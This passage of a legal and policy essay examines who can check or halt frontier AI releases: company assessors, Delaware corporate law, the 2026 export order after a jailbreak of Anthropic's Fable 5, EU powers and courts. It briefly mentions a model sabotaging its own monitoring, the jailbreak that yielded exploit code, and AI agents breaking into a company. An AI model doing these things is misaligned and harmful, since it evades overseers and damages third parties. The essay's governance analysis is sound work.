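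None of the four has any announced power to delay or block a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. The new agreements give the assessors more to look at but don't change that role. If Apollo found that a model was sabotaging its own monitoring, it could tell OpenAI and eventually publish a redacted report, but OpenAI's managers could still release the model.

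### Whether this is an employee's access

In October, METR suggested giving outside researchers roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This is a reasonable test, and the November agreements fall short of it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule might well lead an employee with doubts about a model to keep quiet.

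Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. When he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, nobody had a good answer. The three are not neutral, but the published terms support their main point.

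OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Some of these limits are legitimate because a leak of an unreleased model's code could be dangerous, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to be present when one of its researchers wants to raise a concern.

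A more basic omission, according to Mowshowitz, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A court's monitor does this routinely, and Millstone's contractors had to report to the regulator and the company at the same time. OpenAI's assessors may discover important facts about its models without learning whether managers ignored a warning or skipped a test.

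### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic made the promise about evaluators first, but press accounts of OpenAI's agreements do not include comparable terms for Anthropic's programme. Boise State Public Radio reports only that Anthropic said it would set up a programme.

Under Anthropic's older arrangement, a trust elects some of the company's directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trustees as people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of shares that gives it this power, and the directors it elects were due to become a majority within about four years. The trustees can't veto a model, but they could elect more cautious directors after a reckless release, or elect cautious directors beforehand and hope they resist commercial pressure.

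A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can override the trust by changing its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the experiment went wrong, but investors could also use it if the trustees became too strict. OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases, while Anthropic's trustees are better separated from the business they oversee.

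### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). OpenAI describes its own commitment as having outsiders assess its safety controls, which gives the auditor less access than an employee has and no say over a release.

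The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its four November agreements to the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge when it made that link. OpenAI could meet the accord and claim success without granting the access Altman had promised.

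A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads people about keeping it. In its lawsuit, California calls OpenAI's public statements about safety and security deceptive, and a state could make the same claim against a company that advertised an outside audit while ignoring its results. Such a lawsuit would punish the company after the fact and would not stop a release.

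A statute can also make a company's own promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, a developer that breaks its published safety plan faces penalties that could reach millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). But developers write these plans themselves, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with the law. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's older plan commits it to working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

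### Delaware's rule against giving away the board's power

A developer that wanted to bind itself to an outsider's decision would face a problem in company law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless that law or the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. The rule exists because stockholders elect directors to use their own judgment, which directors can't do if they have promised someone else the final decision.

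The leading recent case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank that Delaware's attorney general later hired to advise her on OpenAI's restructuring. In 2014, just before the bank went public, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action. These covered nearly everything important that a board does. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023.

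In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster struck down the consent requirements. He first considered whether the agreement was an ordinary commercial contract or a way of governing the company. Commercial contracts routinely restrict boards, as when a lender forbids new borrowing until the company repays its loan. Laster decided that this agreement was about governance, and then applied an older test of whether a contract removes the directors' duty to use their own best judgment "in a very substantial way". He thought this one plainly did. He added that the company could lawfully have given Moelis much the same powers through its charter.

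Many companies had similar agreements, and within months Delaware's legislature passed Section 122(18), which has been in force since August 2024. It allows a corporation to promise a current or prospective stockholder, by contract, that it won't take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. The corporation must receive something in return, and the contract can't do anything that the charter could not lawfully do. Directors keep their duties of care and loyalty, so a stockholder can still argue that they breached those duties by signing the contract or carrying it out.

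The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in January 2026. It considered the agreement voidable at most, because the charter could have contained the same powers. A voidable agreement stands unless someone challenges it in time, and the pension fund had waited almost nine years. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a). The new statute protects most agreements with stockholders, but the law on giving similar powers to someone who owns no shares is still unsettled.

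### A contract for an outside veto

OpenAI or Anthropic could promise an independent nonprofit not to release any model above a certain capability level without the nonprofit's written consent. If the nonprofit owned no shares, section 122(18) would not protect the contract. The company could argue that it had bought a certification service, much as a manufacturer might agree not to sell a product until a laboratory has tested it. A stockholder could answer that releasing models is the company's main business and that the board had given that decision away. It would help the company that the veto covers one type of decision instead of 18, but a careful lawyer would not rely on that difference alone.

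The simplest fix is to sell the nonprofit a share. Or an investor could sign the contract with the company and have it require the nonprofit's consent, since the statute does not appear to require the consenting party to be a stockholder. OpenAI's committee already gets its approval right this way, through a contract between the business and the nonprofit, which is a stockholder.

A valid contract is useful only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. The nonprofit would have to learn of a planned release in time to seek an injunction, and pay lawyers to take on a much richer company. It should insist on early notice of every release and on a clause in which the company accepts that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often give weight to such clauses. Without an injunction, the company could ignore the veto and might owe almost nothing in damages, because the forbidden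 release would cost the nonprofit no money. Early notice matters even more if the company plans to publish a model for anyone to download, because no court could then get every copy back.

The two parties could also amend the contract by agreement at any time. A company that found the veto inconvenient could offer the nonprofit more access to its models in exchange for a higher veto threshold, and the public would have no say. At OpenAI, most of the people who would negotiate a change to the committee's contract sit on both boards. The memorandum requires them to send any material amendment to California's attorney general but does not require his consent. He could sue if they eliminated the committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI promised that the committee would keep it, but a narrower definition of "safety and security" would be harder to challenge.

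A company might also buy the outsider that checks it. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its four assessors, but Goodfire turned it down. A nonprofit has no owners to sell it, but it can accept donations or agree to waive its veto. The memorandum also leaves OpenAI's nonprofit free to surrender the special shares through which it controls the business, though it would probably have to give California 21 days' notice. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the advocates want it to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the sale.

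The most durable version would put the veto in the charter and attach it to a special share held by the outside body. Section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to give the board's powers to someone else. The holder of a special class of shares can normally vote down a charter amendment that would weaken its rights. A company can sometimes avoid that vote through a merger, but a well-drafted charter can prevent this. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a clause that requires its approval for disproportionately harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". OpenAI therefore has most of the legal provisions needed for a lasting outside veto, but in September 2026 nearly all the directors of the nonprofit that holds the shares also sat on the board of the business.

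## Government powers to halt an AI model

Governments can restrict an AI model without the developer's agreement, whereas a veto in OpenAI's charter would exist only if OpenAI agreed to it. After the U.S. Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 stayed off for about 18 days. Congress wrote the law behind the order to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and it is doubtful that the law is broad enough to cover the order.

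### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter. Until further notice, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before it exported either model to any country or gave access to a "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The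 company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The letter therefore led to a worldwide shutdown, although it didn't order one. A developer that already verified its users' nationality could have kept the model running for Americans, and a developer could still have used a dangerous model internally with American staff. An export control is thus a poor way to stop a model that is unsafe no matter who uses it.

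Accounts of what led to the letter differ. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' versions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws. The letter contained no explanation. According to 9to5Mac, Axios reported that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, so the jailbreak may not have been its only concern.

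Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave evidence for the company's side. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones and two from OpenAI, and all eight succeeded. If that result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it named the models, and most of them were publicly available, so others could repeat the test. Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence, and the government has published nothing comparable.

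### How the suspension ended

The two sides negotiated daily. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let government-approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. The letter left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

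Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that its researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks even weaker.

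The 30 June letter, which Reuters saw and DW describes, recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is a partisan critic, but the quoted text of the letter supports its reading. The arrangement is a little like a consent decree, except that the government, rather than a judge, decides whether Anthropic has complied.

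### Did the department have the power?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had often used these letters to block sales of computer chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had been used this way before, and using them poses three difficulties.

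A user who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute that answer. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter was broad enough to cover a Canadian accountant as well as a Chinese spy agency.

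The department's best reply is that enough access to a model might amount to obtaining the technology, because of distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules treat source code, which programmers can read, as technology that a company can "release" to a foreigner, but exclude object code, the version that computers run. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, but regulators have never considered that possibility enough to make sharing object code a release.

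Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as the 2018 act requires, what tests it had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. A judge would have asked the same questions, and a developer facing such an order ought to be able to get answers to them.

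Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, and the only known legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after the controls were lifted, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case would have been hard to win because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. Legion would have had to show that the department had clearly gone beyond its statutory power or violated the Constitution. No court has tested the department's theory, so Lutnick or a successor could use it again.

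### A request OpenAI could hardly refuse

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. That seems to conflict with Axios' earlier report that officials had tried to stop Anthropic's launch, unless that attempt was not a formal request.

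OpenAI agreed, but said it did not want this to become the normal way to release models. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had sent the government their names and received feedback. The Commerce Department's testers examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

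The White House denied having approved the release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is legally accurate. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, opposes "overly burdensome regulation" and expressly rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the same administration had forced a competitor's best product off the market. After that, a developer would be unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

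The June order also called for a voluntary scheme under which the government would test advanced models before release. The White House finished the scheme in August but had not published it by the second week of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It reportedly exempts lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. Large developers had seen it, but most open-source developers had not (Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

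The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has a firmer legal basis for acting. It can ask a federal court for an injunction. In 2021, its settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, required the company to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. By October 2026 the FTC was investigating several leading AI developers, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicted that the agency would demand testimony and documents. The FTC is not known to have asked a court to stop a release. Like Florida's attorney general, it would have to connect a model's danger to a deceptive or unfair practice.

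### When a court stopped the Defense Department

Anthropic had already gone to court against the government that year over military use of its models. It would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

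On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction. She accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, but found it likely that the government had used the designation to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The injunction protected Anthropic only partially, because in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute.

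The case was about pressure on a developer to loosen its restrictions, whereas the June order cut off access to a model. It is still relevant to a government veto because it shows that a judge will question a claim of national security when there is good evidence of another motive. The June letter left less to examine because it gave no reasons. Timing would also have been a problem. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction in March, which is fast for a federal court. At that pace, a suit filed on 12 June would have produced an order on 29 June, one day before Lutnick gave way.

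### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a written procedure for what the Commerce Department improvised. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that the leading developers' models exceed. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

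| Step | What the Commission can do | What the developer is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Monitor the model, take complaints from firms that build on it, or receive an alert from its panel of independent scientists | No formal rights yet |
| Documents (Article 91) | Demand technical records and test results | The legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, in writing |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code if needed | The reasons for the request and a deadline for giving access |
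| Measures (Article 93) | Ask for fixes, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Exact grounds, and normally at least ten working days to respond |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, a hearing, and full review by the EU's courts |

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a model can plan attacks on power grids. The Commission asks the developer for its test results and finds them inadequate. It consults a board of representatives from the member states, then appoints experts, who run their own tests and confirm the danger. The Commission can then ask for better safeguards, provided the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The developer can respond by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and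 close the matter through a decision that the public could read, unlike a private letter.

If the developer refuses or the safeguards fail, the Commission can request a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall. Article 93 requires serious and substantiated concern only for the request for safeguards. A recall must simply be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, the harsher step, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the wording is open to dispute.

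A "request" is also stronger than the word suggests, because the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A company sure that its model would earn more than that might still choose to pay. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the Commission's decision, but the decision stays in force while they consider the case unless a judge suspends it.

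The Commission can skip the prior hearing in an emergency, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its action. Anthropic had no equivalent right in June.

No restriction, withdrawal or recall under these articles is publicly known. The powers were only four months old at the beginning of December 2026, and the Commission may have taken some of the earlier steps without announcing them. National authorities in Europe have acted under older law. In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over how it used their data. The order concerned privacy, but it shows that a regulator can interrupt a major AI service and then let it resume on stated terms.

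Article 93's strongest measures apply to models already on the European market, and the act largely exempts research and testing before they reach it. This leaves a large gap in its coverage of the 2026 incidents, since a recall would not have affected the unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Outside checks without a veto

American states have mostly avoided giving anyone the power to block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. If the office learns that a company has broken its plan, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have forbidden developers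 to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a veto of a kind, though the developer would have judged its own model first and a court would have ruled only later. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the final law.

Illinois SB 315 goes further on inspection by requiring outside checks on developers, but it does not let an auditor stop a release. An auditor who found that a developer had skipped its own safety tests could report this, but the model could stay on sale while the state decided what to do. The companies that signed the White House Accord have voluntarily accepted much the same arrangement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026.

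California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would regulate AI auditors but give the state no new power over the models they audit. It would require auditors to register with a state agency, let the public report their misconduct, and restrict them from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. The state could act against dishonest auditors. Auditors would report any problems they found with a model to the company.

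The original version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries their models caused. The private body could have withdrawn the certificate after a bad finding. The developer could still have sold the model, but without that protection.

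The idea behind SB 813 appeared earlier in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed the targets. Because the scheme would be mandatory, a private regulator could hold a real veto. A developer that lost its regulator's approval would have to find another regulator or stop.

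The proposal's main attraction is that private regulators can pay more than governments, which can't easily hire enough people who understand the newest models. But the government must still be able to tell when a private regulator is failing. It can count car crashes, but the accidents that most worry AI researchers are rare and possibly catastrophic, so a lax regulator might look excellent for years. Meanwhile, developers could gradually move to the least strict regulator.

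### Should a government have a veto?

The idea has support inside the industry. Shortly before the Fable order, Amodei wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. A company that holds back a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds every company removes that worry. Officials may also know from secret intelligence that a foreign army is already exploiting a model, which no private assessor could find out. The June order got a specific weakness fixed in under three weeks, whereas the assessors now working inside OpenAI can only recommend a fix.

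The case against draws on the same events. Amodei had also asked for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the order had none. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. In September Lutnick said he now trusted the company, adding that "they've done what we asked" and "they're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other developers will have noticed that he seemed to be talking about the company's loyalty, when a safety regulator would be expected to talk about the model.

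A veto also has no effect if its holder won't use it. In June the administration acted within days on a disputed jailbreak that had harmed nobody. In July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and no comparable order against OpenAI is known. Export law may partly explain the difference, since it barely covers an American company's experiments on its own computers. But the contrast suggests that the government acted where it had a convenient legal tool, not necessarily where the danger was greatest.

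These objections apply more to the June order than to government vetoes in general. At Millstone, the NRC kept three reactors shut down for years under a published licence, with public meetings, and hardly anyone accused it of settling a political score. The European procedure has most of these features on paper. An American statute could allow an emergency suspension that expires after, say, two weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and gives the developer a hearing. It could also require an independent test before a suspension or within days of one. In the Fable case, the most useful test would have been to give the same task to models already on sale, as Anthropic did. If the Commerce Department's own testers had done this before 12 June, Lutnick would have known whether shutting down Fable 5 would deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get from other models.

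## What judges can and cannot decide well

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without publishing any test of whether other models gave attackers the same help. In a courtroom, Anthropic's lawyers would have raised that question at the first hearing. But few judges know much about AI, and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether courts should manage anything complicated. Applied to AI, the sceptics' argument has four premises:

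- Releasing or withholding a model has many effects that depend on one another.
- A trial shows the judge two sides and the facts that those sides select.
- Judges lack technical training.
- Court orders adapt slowly.

The sceptics would conclude that judges should not control releases. That conclusion also assumes that judges would decide worse than whoever would otherwise decide, usually the developer's own managers in the United States.

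### Effects that spread

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) gave the classic account of problems that don't suit a court. He argued that a court differs from other decision-makers because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a problem makes that participation meaningless, a court is the wrong place for it.

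Fuller had in mind "polycentric", or many-centred, problems, which he compared to a spider web. Pulling on one strand changes the tension everywhere, and pulling twice as hard may snap a weak strand and produce a different pattern. If a court set the price of aluminium, it would change demand for dozens of other materials. Each possible price would affect a different set of people, so the judge could not determine who should be heard.

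A model release is fairly similar. If a judge delays a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers lose a tool, but so do the people who repair the flaws. Some customers will move to a rival whose safeguards may be worse. A six-month delay wouldn't have six times the effect of a one-month delay, since in six months investors might have left or a competitor might have published a similar model for anyone to download.

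In Fuller's own safety example, a court finds a railway company negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the company must now build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents could kill more people than the crossings did. Judge Alsup's first plan for PG&E had the same fault. It required the company to ignore the reliability of service when deciding which lines to switch off, although blackouts can also kill people.

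In 2005 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the Interior Department to disconnect computers from the internet because hackers might reach records of money it managed for Native Americans. He issued the order in *Cobell v. Norton*, a long lawsuit over that money. The following year the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the network was vulnerable but set the order aside. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown how an attack would directly harm them, and that disconnecting the computers would hurt the department and the public. A plaintiff who asks a court to switch off an AI model should expect the same objections.

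But Fuller thought the difference was one of degree, because almost every case has some polycentric elements. Sabel and Simon (2004) take this point further in *Destabilization Rights*. An ordinary negligence ruling can change what a product costs, what people buy instead and which technologies companies develop, and the judge sees only a small part of this. People who dislike the results usually criticise the legal rule, and few say courts shouldn't hear negligence cases. American courts have also restructured much of the oil, tobacco, cement and film industries under antitrust law.

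This reply proves that courts often take on polycentric problems, but not that they solve them well. In AI cases, Fuller's objection is weak against the order that locked one alleged stalker's ChatGPT account, because that order had little effect on anyone else. It is very strong against the freeze on frontier development that four nonprofits requested in November 2026.

### What a trial brings out

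Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, made the best-known argument about evidence in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). He distinguished historical facts, which concern what happened between the parties, from social facts, the recurring patterns of behaviour on which a policy depends. Trials are designed to establish historical facts. A judge who wants to know how thousands of people outside the case will respond to an order has to rely on whatever evidence the two sides found useful to present, and the plaintiff's situation may not be typical of theirs.

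The dissenting justices made a similar argument in *Brown v. Plata*, the 2011 case on crowding in California's prisons. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the trial judges had presented policy judgments as findings of fact when they predicted that the state could hold fewer prisoners without endangering the public. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the judges had relied on outdated information. He also cited Philadelphia, where a court had limited the jail population in the 1990s. Over 18 months, police rearrested released prisoners for thousands of new crimes, and prosecutors charged them with 79 murders.

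California's experience is only a partial test of these predictions, because the state met the order largely by keeping lower-level offenders in county jails. In a 2013 study for the Public Policy Institute of California, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found no clear effect on violent crime after the state began to reduce its prison population, but about 24,000 more car thefts a year. The trial judges were therefore roughly right about violent crime and too optimistic about property crime.

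Abram Chayes, also at Harvard, thought the sceptics were describing an old-fashioned kind of lawsuit. His *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) answered Fuller's article before it was published, because the manuscript had circulated for years. In cases about schools or prisons, Chayes wrote, the judge had become an active participant rather than a passive umpire between two parties. Many groups take part, the judge can appoint experts and advisory committees, and the parties negotiate much of the remedy. A judge who notices that an important group is missing can refuse to go on until it joins.

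He also thought courts had some advantages over government agencies in gathering information. Each side has a strong reason to produce evidence and to attack the other's. The information reaches the judge without passing through a bureaucracy first. And a judge must respond to a complaint that an agency could ignore.

The cases support what Chayes says about past and present facts. Alsup learned through questioning that PG&E ignored uncleared trees when it chose which lines to switch off. Henderson heard a California official refuse to treat prisoners' deaths as an emergency under the state's hiring rules. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified that the company's safety committee had twice asked for a release to be delayed.

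In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) expects lawsuits to force secretive AI companies to reveal more, but she warns that a judge may build a general rule on unrepresentative facts. A company can also sometimes avoid disclosure. OpenAI stopped trying to keep a libel case in federal court when the judge told it that it would have to identify the members of its limited liability companies for the case to stay there.

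Chayes was much less sure about predictions. He asked whether a judge without special training could handle them, even with expert help, and he admitted that some court-run reforms might fail. Judge Amit Mehta had the same worry in 2025 when deciding how to restore competition after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He wrote that this required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

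The early critics also doubted that judges could make their orders work. In Sabel and Simon's summary, a court's power is too narrow because it covers only the parties, and too shallow because it acts mainly on senior officials while their subordinates do the work. Rikers fits this description well. The jails commissioner told Judge Swain that he faced no obstacles, yet the guards' use of force stayed high. At an AI company, an order could bind the engineers who knew about it, but not a competitor training a similar model.

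### Setting goals without designing the product

The federal government's first dispute with Microsoft over its web browser shows what can happen when a judge's order depends on how software works. In 1994 Microsoft accepted a consent decree that limited its power to make computer manufacturers take other products with Windows. The decree allowed "integrated products", and Microsoft said that Windows 95 and its browser, Internet Explorer, together formed such a product. In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop requiring manufacturers to install the browser. He described the problem as Microsoft forcing them to take the browser's "software code", but Microsoft replied that Windows would not run without it.

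The two sides then agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting manufacturers hide the browser's icon. The code stayed in place, and four lines of programming were enough to open the browser. This made the judge's order much less useful than he seems to have intended.

On appeal in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (1998), Judges Stephen Williams and Patricia Wald disagreed about how closely a court should examine a product's design. Williams, writing for the majority, thought courts "ill equipped to evaluate the benefits of high-tech product design" and would ask only whether Microsoft had a plausible claim that combining the products brought some advantage. Wald would have weighed the benefits against the evidence that browsers were a separate market. The majority reversed Jackson's order, partly because he had not given Microsoft proper notice that he might issue it.

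Three years later, in a broader antitrust case, the full appeals court was more willing to judge the same product. It upheld a finding, made after a long trial, that Microsoft had mixed the browser's code with the operating system's to protect its monopoly. The court did so because Microsoft had offered no adequate justification. The judges could ask Microsoft for a reason and check whether the evidence supported it, without having to redesign Windows. Similarly, a judge who doesn't know how to build AI models or safeguards could still ask OpenAI why it left safeguards off its models during training.

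Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin studied judges who ordered changes in prisons in *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998). They found that judges with no experience of running prisons had borrowed standards from people who had run them, particularly the American Correctional Association and the federal Bureau of Prisons. Feeley and Rubin accepted that this was policymaking and defended it as a normal part of a judge's work.

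Sabel and Simon describe a later change in how judges write such orders. Older decrees often tried to prescribe everything an institution should do. Newer ones set goals, let the institution choose its methods, and provide for measuring the results and revising the goals with the people affected. In these cases the judge mainly contributes by declaring that the existing situation can't continue, which pushes the parties to negotiate. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017), which compares these cases with bankruptcy, also reports a move from specific instructions to "framework" decrees.

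An order of this kind might bar an AI developer's agents in training from reaching the internet without a named person's approval. The company would decide how to comply, and an outside team would keep trying to get an agent onto the internet without approval. The judge would read the results and would not have to choose a network design.

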